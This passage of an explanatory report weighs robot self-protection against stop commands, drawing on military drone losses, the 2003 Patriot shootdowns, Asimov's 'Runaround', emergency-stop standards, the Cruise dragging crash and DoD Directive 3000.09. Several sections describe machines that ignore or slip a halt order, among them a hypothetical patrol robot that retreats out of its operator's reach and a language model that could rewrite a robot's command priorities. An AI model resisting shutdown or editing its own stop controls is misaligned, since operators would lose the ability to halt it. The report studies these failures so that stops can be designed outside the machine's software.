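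Expendable robots can be easier to stop. Using PX4's kill switch in flight will probably wreck the drone, which is easier to accept at $5,000 than at $30 million. If the drone carries a warhead, the operator still has to consider where it will fall. Engineers can also leave out the damage penalty, so a halt order no longer has to outweigh it. But a robot without a damage penalty can still have an instrumental reason to protect itself, as the patrol robot did.

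### Losses that commanders don't accept

Commanders sometimes accept losses of expensive machines too. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large American surveillance and attack drone, costs about $30 million. Yemen's Houthi forces shot down seven of them in less than six weeks in the spring of 2025, and US forces kept flying Reapers. Because no pilots were aboard, the US could treat the losses as mainly financial, at more than $200 million.

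When a robot carries secrets, losing them can do its owner more harm than losing the machine, as happened when an RQ-170 ended up in Iranian hands. Some designers would have a robot destroy itself to prevent capture. But a navy may also send a crewed ship into a confrontation to recover a drone boat with no secrets, even though the boat's main advantage is that it has no crew. In August 2022 an Iranian vessel took a small American drone boat, a Saildrone Explorer, under tow in the Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians let the boat go after about four hours. According to the Navy, the boat used commercially available technology and stored no sensitive information.

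Soldiers can become attached to robots as well. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel for research published in 2013. Some had named their robots, and some felt angry or sad when one was destroyed, although they said this did not affect their work. The journalist Joel Garreau described in 2007 how an army colonel halted a test of a mine-clearing robot that was losing its legs to mines one at a time. The robot was working as intended, but the colonel called the test inhumane.

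Paperwork may do more than affection to discourage units from risking their robots. Units that have to explain every missing drone tend to leave their drones unused. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to account for small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and no longer as durable property.

The case for expendability is weakest when people need a robot to keep protecting them. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft that flies ahead of a fighter does its job if it takes a missile in the fighter's place, but a robot that shoots down missiles aimed at a camp has to survive the first attack to stop the second. For the camp's robot, L in the formula above includes the people there, so even a designer who places no value on the robot has reason to let it defend itself.

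### Shooting back

Operators have already used armed drones against the aircraft hunting them. In December 2002, an Iraqi MiG-25 attacked an American Predator drone over Iraq. The drone's operators fired back with a Stinger missile, but it missed, and the MiG shot the drone down. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has fitted Magura drone boats with anti-aircraft missiles, and says the boats shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. Remote operators made the decisions in these cases, but other designs would leave more of the decision to the machine.

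In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, the US Navy engineer John Canning proposes that autonomous machines attack only weapons and that human operators control any attack on people. The robot would first warn an enemy soldier that it was about to destroy the soldier's weapon, so that the soldier could drop it. A robot can risk giving that warning because losing a robot matters less than losing a person.

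But Canning also expected armed robots to draw fire. His list of defences for them includes "Take out the source of incoming fire", because, he reasoned, the shooter has already shown hostile intent. Arkin told Ubois that aiming at the weapon could be legal even if the person holding it also died. He preferred a stricter principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, under which the attacker must also try to minimise harm to non-combatants.

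Both Canning and Arkin cite the American Patriot air-defence system as an autonomous weapon already in service, because it can run in a fully automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots twice shot down allied aircraft.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet, ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a US Army Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The crew's display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming towards them. Their equipment sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired a Patriot missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

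The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, reports that the Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had.

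The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. The Board concluded that if this crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to relay radio messages through another battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. People decided to fire, based on what the machine showed them.

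The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the Patriot's identification signal, had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. The Patriot battery could send an encrypted query, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its poor communications may have made those codes harder to get.

The American investigation reached a narrower conclusion. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules, and that nobody had been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules themselves among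 the causes. On the day both countries' findings came out, the defence minister Ivor Caplin stressed to Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

Better communications alone might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. A US Navy F/A-18 pilot died in the other Patriot incident, in April 2003. Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile (Washington Post, 2004). An Australian Army article on The Cove, a professional-development site, describes the Tornado's loss as a "swiss-cheese" case, in which several separate weaknesses coincided.

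The day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was tracking the jet and fired an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, hitting the radar of a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but both machines and crews had identified friendly forces as threats.

The Tornado case supports Arkin's argument in one important way. The crew had a minute, and waiting would probably have saved two lives. If the battery had been uncrewed and had nobody to protect, its owners could have risked losing a radar to find out what was approaching. But the crew could have died if the missile had been real, and the battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack. Removing the crew would have eliminated the risk to them, but the ground troops would still have needed protection.

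### Whether a robot can act in self-defence

In an armed conflict, a robot usually needs no right of self-defence to shoot at enemy soldiers, because they are lawful targets whether or not they have fired first. A US Air Force lawyer quoted by Canning says that once a person is a military objective, it makes no legal difference whether an attacker aims at the person or the gun. Civilians who attack military equipment can lose their legal protection from attack while they do so. Lawyers disagree more about a robot on peacetime patrol, and about one that cannot tell who is approaching it.

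On a broad view, a robot is a means for a state to exercise its right to defend itself, like a gun on a ship, so the robot's own lack of rights does not matter. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises that right against an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice did not exclude that mining a single military vessel could trigger it. The US military also gives commanders a right and a duty to defend their units, and a commander can argue that the unit includes its uncrewed vehicles. A 2023 Pentagon directive exempts some human-supervised weapons that defend such vehicles from an extra review, provided they target only equipment.

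On a narrower view, the right to kill in self-defence depends on a threat to somebody's life. The UN's 1990 principles on the use of force by police allow officers to fire at people only to counter a grave threat of death or serious injury. An attack on a robot alone threatens neither. Outside armed conflict, the robot could dodge or shoot down an incoming missile, but it could not shoot a person merely to save itself. Defenders of the broad view can reply that a stolen robot may carry explosives, or that its loss may leave the people it guards exposed. The narrow view can also allow force in those cases, but the justification would be the danger to people.

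An uncrewed boat may not qualify as a warship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its having a crew under military discipline. A state can still claim immunity for the boat as government property. When a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater glider in December 2016, the United States called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded it back. China returned it five days later. Such immunity means that others should leave the glider alone, but it does not settle whether the glider may use force if they don't.

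States have often treated the loss of an uncrewed aircraft as less serious than the loss of a crew. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the US protested but did not use force. These were political decisions made afterwards, so they are weak evidence about what a drone could lawfully have done at the time.

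Much of the argument concerns what a robot may do before anyone attacks it. *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) uses the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, as its example of an autonomous weapon. A radar station that waits for proof that a Harpy is attacking may be destroyed before it can respond. The research organisation CNA (2018) argued that international talks on autonomous weapons had often neglected how forces would use them, including for self-defence. CNA also gave air defence as a setting where weapons rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them. The USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is a serious counterexample, and the loss of a British Tornado to a US Patriot missile in 2003 shows that air defences can also endanger friendly crews.

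Lawyers often judge such early action by a standard that the American statesman Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This standard is harder to meet when a robot is expendable, because its owner can nearly always choose to lose it instead. Supporters of the broad view can answer that an enemy who knows this could destroy uncrewed vehicles one after another at little risk. The owner could still respond to those attacks, but people would decide how, and they would have more than a minute to do so.

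## The case for ranking the stop command above self-protection

Machine-safety engineers hold that a robot can protect itself as much as its owner likes, provided that a stop command always outranks self-protection and reaches the motors without passing through the software it has to stop. They then don't need to settle how much the robot is worth, because the operator's halt would work equally well whether the patrol robot's damage penalty was 10 or 10,000. Such a stop command is fairly easy to build into a factory arm or a tracked vehicle, but much harder to build into a machine that needs power to stay upright or in the air.

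### Asimov's robot that ran in circles

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known ranking of this kind. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. An order to stop should therefore always override self-protection. Yet *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the first story to state all three laws, describes a robot whose self-protection kept it from carrying out an order.

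Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later it has not returned, and radio tracking shows it circling the pool.

Powell works out why Speedy is circling the pool. In Asimov's robots, each law sets up a "potential" that pushes the robot towards or away from an action. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so its manufacturer strengthened the Third Law. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law's potential was weak. Carbon monoxide near the pool corrodes iron, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. Speedy circles at the distance where the two potentials balance.

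Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength O. The danger begins 5 miles out, and the push away from it grows steadily to a maximum of S at the pool. At a distance of d miles:

push = S × (1 − d/5)

If O is greater than S, the robot reaches the pool. Otherwise it gets stuck where push equals pull, at d = 5 × (1 − O/S).

| Case | O | S | Where the robot ends up |
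|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot, casual order | 12 | 10 | At the pool |
| Speedy, casual order | 12 | 20 | 2 miles away |
| Speedy, urgent order | 25 | 20 | At the pool |

The engineers try to drive Speedy home by throwing oxalic acid behind it, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. If the gas adds 4 to the push, the balance point moves from 2 miles to 3. Speedy retreats, but returns to its old circle when the gas drifts away. Powell realises that changing either potential only moves the balance point. He walks out into the sunlight, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him, and the First Law overrides the other two. The engineers then send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and it comes back in 42 minutes.

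Asimov's characters recite the laws as a strict ranking, but Speedy's brain gives each law a weight and adds them up. Under a strict ranking, a robot first compares actions by how well they carry out the order, and considers damage only to break ties. Speedy would have gone to the pool whatever the value of S, although it could still have picked the least corrosive route. Some proposals for AI agents rank whole scoring functions in the same way.

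A weighted sum can imitate a ranking if obedience has enough weight, but the weight required depends on the other terms in the sum. When the patrol robot came under fire, withdrawing improved its score by 0.35P − 10, where P is the damage penalty. With P at 100, any penalty for disobedience above 25 keeps the robot in place. If the owner later fits an expensive sensor and an engineer doubles P to protect it, the penalty for disobedience has to exceed 60. A penalty of 30 would no longer be enough, and nobody might notice until the robot ignored a halt command. Speedy's manufacturer made the same kind of change when it raised one number for a more expensive model. The manufacturer announced the change in advance, but Donovan still gave the order in the usual way.

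Real robots have got stuck much as Speedy did. Since the 1980s, many roboticists have steered robots with artificial potential fields, in which the goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the software adds up the forces. Oussama Khatib published an influential version in 1986, and Arkin also added up vectors from several behaviours in his early work on robot navigation. The forces can cancel out before the robot reaches its goal, for example in front of a U-shaped wall, and the robot then stands still or moves back and forth.

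Strict ranking has a drawback too. If every order outranks self-protection, one careless order can destroy a robot as expensive as a battleship. Donovan didn't know about the gas, and would probably have preferred Speedy to come back and report it. Safety engineers avoid much of this problem by giving only stop commands the highest rank. The patrol robot's planner could then weigh an order to advance against the risk of damage, but would have to obey an order to halt.

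Asimov, by contrast, ranks the stop command below protecting humans. While Powell waits for Speedy, the older robot that carried him out starts walking over to save him. Powell orders it to stop, but it keeps coming because the First Law outranks the Second. A real robot with this ranking would ignore its stop button whenever its software concluded, rightly or wrongly, that stopping would hurt someone.

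The older robot also breaks a second safeguard. Its makers built it to walk only with a human on its shoulders, to reassure a nervous public, but the First Law overrides that rule as well. Factory robots have a more reliable equivalent. A technician working within reach of the arm holds a switch half pressed, and the arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard. The switch has its own safety circuit, so the program that moves the arm cannot override it.

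### Letting somebody else take over

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people work with automation, proposed three laws to replace Isaac Asimov's. They objected that robots could not reliably recognise people or understand spoken orders. They also thought Asimov's laws made the robot responsible for safety, when its owner or manufacturer is legally liable.

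Their first law therefore applies to people, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. Their second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. It might ignore a hacker, for instance, and if someone lacks the authority to make a request, ask them to have a superior confirm it. Their third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as protecting itself still allows a smooth transfer of control to others. In *Want responsible robotics?* (2009), Woods gives the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to, in which case control should pass smoothly to the right person.

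Asimov's Third Law allows the patrol robot to withdraw behind a ridge, where the operator's orders cannot reach it, until somebody orders it not to. Murphy and Woods's third law would apply before anyone gives an order, because it allows the robot to withdraw only if the operator can still take over. Their law therefore covers the part of shutdown compliance that requires a robot to leave the means of stopping it intact.

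Murphy and Woods also argued for more self-protection. A cheap robot vacuum could detect stairs, yet many expensive robots had no comparable protection. Bomb-disposal and military robots often relied entirely on a remote operator, who might be tired and working from a delayed picture. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to build "guarded motion", in which software blocks a dangerous move unless the operator insists on it. Murphy and Woods suspected that buyers didn't want to pay for the extra sensors because they underestimated how often things go wrong.

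Their scheme gives humans less authority than a safety engineer would. They accept that when there is very little time to react, designers may stop a pilot from overriding software that keeps an aircraft within its safe limits. Engineers testing automatic ground avoidance on an F-16 in 1998 similarly kept the pilot from controlling roll during a recovery. Matching responses to roles also requires someone to define the roles and the robot to recognise who has which. A red button on the machine avoids both problems because anyone nearby can press it.

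### Keeping the stop out of the robot's software

The factory stop categories described earlier come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts the motors' power at once, or category 1, which brakes the motors before cutting their power. The designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. A category 2 stop would leave the motors powered, so a fault could restart them. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a motor manufacturer's manual, quotes the standard's rule that an emergency stop "shall override all other functions and operations in all modes".

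ISO 13850, the standard for designing emergency stops, has the same rule with one exception. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition, explains that the stop must work at all times and override every other function, but must not impair devices that release trapped people. If a press has closed on somebody's arm, the emergency stop shouldn't prevent a colleague from opening it. The current edition, from 2015, keeps the rule.

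Engineers traditionally build such a stop with wiring. While the machine runs, current flows through two closed contacts in the button to a safety relay. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, which cuts the current to the relay and makes it open two switches on the motors' power supply. Either switch can cut the power alone, so the stop still works if one sticks. A broken wire also stops the machine. The button stays down until someone releases it, and releasing it doesn't restart the machine. The robot's main computer may get a signal that someone has pressed the button, but it can't close the switches again, however large a bonus its planner gets for survival.

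Many newer machines use dedicated safety electronics for part of the stop function. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes an industrial robot controller with separate inputs for emergency stops and for protective stops, which opening a gate might trigger. The owner can configure whether a stop is category 0 or 1. The inputs are designed so that no single fault should disable the stop.

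That controller follows the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the new edition absorbed a separate specification for robots that work alongside people and replaced the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term makes sense because an arm that is safe to touch when it holds a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife. The revision also made the requirements for safety-related control systems more explicit and added cybersecurity. The general rule that an emergency stop overrides everything else comes from ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, so it doesn't depend on either edition of the robot standard.

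Refineries and chemical plants have applied the same principle for decades. Their safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite them as an established form of kill switch. Each safety system usually has its own sensors, computer and valves, so a fault in the plant's control system doesn't disable it.

An uncrewed vehicle has no wire to its operator, so a remote stop must pass through a radio and some electronics. The signal can still bypass the navigation software if the radio receiver connects directly to the safety relay. Engineers also use devices that stop the vehicle or override its software when something goes wrong on board.

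The simplest safeguard is a watchdog timer, a circuit that cuts the power or restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting its countdown. With a 50-millisecond timer, a robot moving at 2 metres per second when its software freezes travels 10 centimetres before the circuit acts, plus its braking distance. But a watchdog mainly detects software that has stopped running properly. If the patrol robot's planner is working normally and has decided to drive away from its post, it will keep resetting the timer.

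Designers can also rank the programs that can control the motors. In 1986, Rodney Brooks described robots in which one behaviour could suppress another's output. In the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software, a program called twist_mux receives speed commands from several sources and passes on only those from the active source with the highest priority. If the joystick outranks the navigation program, an operator can take over by moving the stick.

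A stop command sent in this way may not last, because twist_mux normally ignores a source that has sent nothing for a short time. If the operator sends "speed zero" once and the joystick then sends nothing more, the navigation program regains control, perhaps half a second later, and the robot can drive off again. To prevent this, twist_mux also has locks, which block every source below a chosen priority until someone releases them. But all of this is ordinary software, so a language model with permission to edit the robot's files, like the one that controlled Palisade Research's robot dog, could change the priorities.

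A more powerful approach is run-time assurance, the method behind automatic ground avoidance in the F-16. In a general version that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple one when necessary. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the simple controller work.

Stefan Mitsch and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published proofs of this kind for ground robots in 2013. One of their conditions extends the stopping-distance formula from the F-16 discussion. Suppose the monitor checks the robot every ε seconds. In the worst case, the robot is moving at speed v and accelerates at rate A until the next check, then brakes at rate b. To avoid a fixed obstacle, it needs a distance of more than:

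v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + εv)

For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with A at 1 and b at 2 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, this comes to about 1.31 metres. Braking takes 1 metre of that, and the other 31 centimetres allow for the delay between checks. The proof holds for any program that proposes the movements, including a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the brakes and sensors perform as the model assumes. Engineers can use the same monitor to enforce a stop by having it permit only braking once the command arrives.

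Recent tests give another reason to put such limits outside an AI model. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which researchers let three AI models control pairs of robot arms and asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused on safety grounds only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The results suggest that designers can't count on a model to recognise when the arm it controls should not move, though the trials didn't measure how often a model would disobey a stop command.

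### Machines that fall when the power goes

The main objection to this approach is that some machines are unsafe without power. A factory arm with good brakes stays where it is, but a humanoid falls over and a multicopter drops. Without air resistance, a multicopter that loses power at 50 metres would hit the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 kilometres per hour.

A walking robot often can't even stop where it is. In 2006 Jerry Pratt and colleagues described the "capture point", the place where a robot has to put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, this is ahead of the robot's centre of mass by:

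v × √(h/g)

Here v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To stop, a humanoid walking at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up has to plant a foot about 30 centimetres ahead of that centre. At 2 metres per second the distance is about 60 centimetres. The robot may therefore need to take another step to obey "halt", and its software has to work out where to place it.

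A category 1 stop on a humanoid depends on the software that keeps the robot upright. If that software is working, the robot can come to rest and sit down before it loses power. But if someone pressed the stop button because the balance software was malfunctioning, a controlled stop may not work. A category 0 stop bypasses the software and makes the robot fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

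Standards bodies have only recently begun to address this. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's description, "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or wheels.

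By June 2026 the responsible committee was consulting on a draft. Novanta belongs to the working group, and its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. The standard won't cover drones, military robots or machines that an operator steers continuously, so people who build patrol robots will need other guidance.

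A sudden stop can also cause problems when a machine isn't at risk of falling. In *Physical AI Safety* (November 2026), Gill-Lakhowal discussed what an industrial robot should do if it loses permission to continue in the middle of a job. A computer can undo a half-finished bank transfer, but a robot arm that stops while moving a sheet of glass may leave the glass hanging over a walkway. Gill-Lakhowal wants companies to approve in advance how the robot should end each action.

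Some factories already have suitable rules. PackML, a standard for packaging machines, defines states such as "holding" and "aborting", and many valves move to a fixed open or closed position when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking for gaps by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Companies should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved that plan.

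A robot can lose permission to act without having a fault or being in danger, and a safe action may still be unauthorised. This matters for self-protection because a robot can keep moving under an approved escape plan after it has lost permission. If the patrol robot's plan is to reach cover and then halt, the robot can follow the plan and still drive away from the place where the operator wanted it to stop.

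### The robotaxi that moved again

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how badly an automatic move to safety can go wrong. A driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports commissioned by Cruise.

A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, which put her in the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. The next nine seconds went as follows:

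| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car's software had lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the crash as a side impact. It then started to pull over, as its designers intended after a side impact, to get out of traffic and reach a "minimal risk condition". The industry uses this term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to an objective minimum. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour while a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view. It might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the wheel slip had not ended the manoeuvre. The investigators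 found no hardware or software failure, though a mapping error helped trigger the pullover.

Cruise's pullover was a failsafe to keep a stopped car from causing another crash, so it only partly counts as self-preservation. But it resembles the patrol robot's retreat towards the medics, since both machines move automatically to a supposedly safer place without detecting the person in the way. Ranking a stop command above the pullover would not have prevented the dragging from starting, because someone would have had to give the command within a twentieth of a second. The machine also has to wait long enough for a person to give the command.

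Koopman argues that after hitting what might have been a person, the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends the same and suggests a safety driver in the car as another option. The remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear much of what had happened, so even a ten-second wait might have been enough. PX4 pauses in a similar way, with a hold before most failsafes.

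Waiting can also cause problems. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism encouraged the company to get its cars moving quickly. A car that waits on a level crossing could be in serious danger. Koopman still considers a brief wait justified after a collision, because situations vary so much and the sensors may miss what is underneath the car.

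The people beside the car had little direct control over it. Emergency responders, who arrived about eight minutes after the crash, had to use the car's communication link to ask Cruise's remote staff in Arizona to keep it from moving. Later that month, after a dispute over whether Cruise had told regulators about the dragging, California suspended Cruise's permits. Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

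### Stopping a machine that needs its motors

Safety engineers have several replies to the objection that a balancing or flying machine can't simply lose power. One is to separate the software that keeps the machine stable from the software that chooses its tasks. On a humanoid, the stop button would signal an independent safety controller, which would immediately block all the planner's commands and let only a small sit-down routine control the legs. The stop would still depend on some software, but the planner couldn't interfere, even if stopping conflicted with its goals. Engineers can also test a fixed routine more thoroughly than a large neural network. The robot may still fail to sit down safely if it is already too far off balance or the routine has a fault.

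Another reply is to put the robot in a posture from which it can safely lose power. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics launched Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work close to people, in September 2026. The robot continuously looks for people and, when it detects them, avoids them, stops or sits down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) compares this to cowering.

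The posture is meant to protect the person, although it looks like self-preservation. A robot that is already on its knees has less far to fall, so cutting its power should be less dangerous. Because it gets down before anyone presses a button, it also needs less time for a controlled stop. But the method depends on detecting people reliably, and Cruise's car lost track of a pedestrian it had been following for more than half a minute. A promotional video also can't show how often Digit 5 fails to react.

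Designers can also put a time limit on the controlled part of a stop. Many industrial motor drives have a function called Safe Stop 1. In its timed version, the drive starts slowing the motor when the command arrives, and a safety timer removes the motor's torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has stopped. If a humanoid needs two seconds to sit down, an engineer might set the timer to three. If the software ignored the command and the robot kept walking at 1.5 metres per second, it could travel 4.5 metres before it lost power and fell. The engineer can't guarantee that the robot will sit down, but can use this distance to work out how far away to keep people.

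The same limit works less well for a drone. Landing from 60 metres at 2 metres per second takes 30 seconds. In that time, a drone that ignored the command and kept flying at 15 metres per second would travel 450 metres. An independent circuit could instead cut the motors and release a parachute without waiting for the autopilot, but the parachute needs some height to open, and the wind then determines where the drone lands.

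The patrol robot needs a delay less. If it had ten seconds to reach cover and drove at 3 metres per second, it would travel 30 metres towards the medics. If its brakes use springs to clamp the wheels when the power fails, it can hold still on a slope with everything switched off. A safety engineer would therefore give it only enough time to brake, even if it then has to sit under fire.

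## What military doctrine and law require

Factory standards don't bind an army, though a safety engineer can still recommend that the patrol robot halt under fire. Armed forces write their own rules for autonomous machines, and these deal mainly with stopping a weapon from firing and much less with stopping a vehicle from driving away.

The best-known example is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. It covers both weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define.

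### What the directive requires about stopping

An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a drone may hunt radar trucks inside a 5-kilometre square for 20 minutes, and the truck it is chasing drives out of the square. The drone has to turn away or ask the operator, and if it has lost radio contact, it has to turn away. This rule doesn't help a commander who changes their mind while the drone is still within its limits.

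The directive requires "clear procedures" for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. But it sets no maximum time for a deactivation to take effect, and it doesn't require the control to bypass the software it has to stop, as the wiring of a factory emergency stop traditionally does. The word "functions" also allows a design in which the operator can turn off a robot's gun but not its wheels.

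The directive incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021, and more than 50 states have endorsed a US-led declaration with similar wording. The principle applies more clearly to a robot that malfunctions than to one that retreats. If the patrol robot's designers programmed it to withdraw after three impacts, they intended the withdrawal, even though the operator doesn't want it. A control that can deactivate a malfunctioning robot will probably work on a retreating one too, but the principle doesn't require anyone to test that.

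None of these clauses guarantees that a person can intervene throughout an attack. The directive uses the term "operator-supervised" for autonomous weapons that let an operator end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but senior officials can approve autonomous weapons without this feature. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive. But that phrase doesn't appear in the directive, and a commander could arguably exercise the required judgment before launch, by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target.

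### Weapons that defend a robot

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and the Pentagon needs a second round of approvals before fielding it. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon breaks off attacks when it should, that operators can deactivate it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

Since 2023, operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles have been exempt from this review if they target only equipment. This exemption is worded more loosely than the older one for bases and crewed vehicles, which covers only intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks".

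If an army mounted a gun on the patrol robot to shoot down incoming drones automatically while the operator watched, the gun would not need senior review. As worded, the exemption would also cover a gun that fired at an enemy vehicle before the vehicle attacked, provided the purpose was to defend the robot. A gun that could select soldiers as targets would need the review.

An exempt weapon still has to pass tests and a legal review, and its operator must still be able to end an attack. The operator loses that ability if an enemy jams the radio. The directive's 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from starting to select their own targets when communications were lost. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission may change little for semi-autonomous weapons, given how the directive defines them. But the current text also has no explicit rule on lost communications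 for supervised autonomous weapons, such as the gun on the patrol robot.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't remove the directive's general requirement for deactivation procedures.

### Why most retreats fall outside the directive

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, so it doesn't cover a supply robot that retraces its path after losing contact or a reconnaissance drone that dives away from an interceptor. It covers the patrol robot only if the robot carries a weapon. Even then, the rule about breaking off an attack doesn't apply when the robot is driving away without shooting. The operator would have to rely on the deactivation procedures, and on the designers having included driving among the functions those procedures cover.

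Other Pentagon documents partly cover unarmed systems. The 2020 principles apply to unarmed AI as well, although a retreat that follows a fixed rule may not count as AI. The abort function in the Department's 2021 safety guide is also meant for unarmed systems, but the guide doesn't have the force of a directive.

### The revision due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public one.

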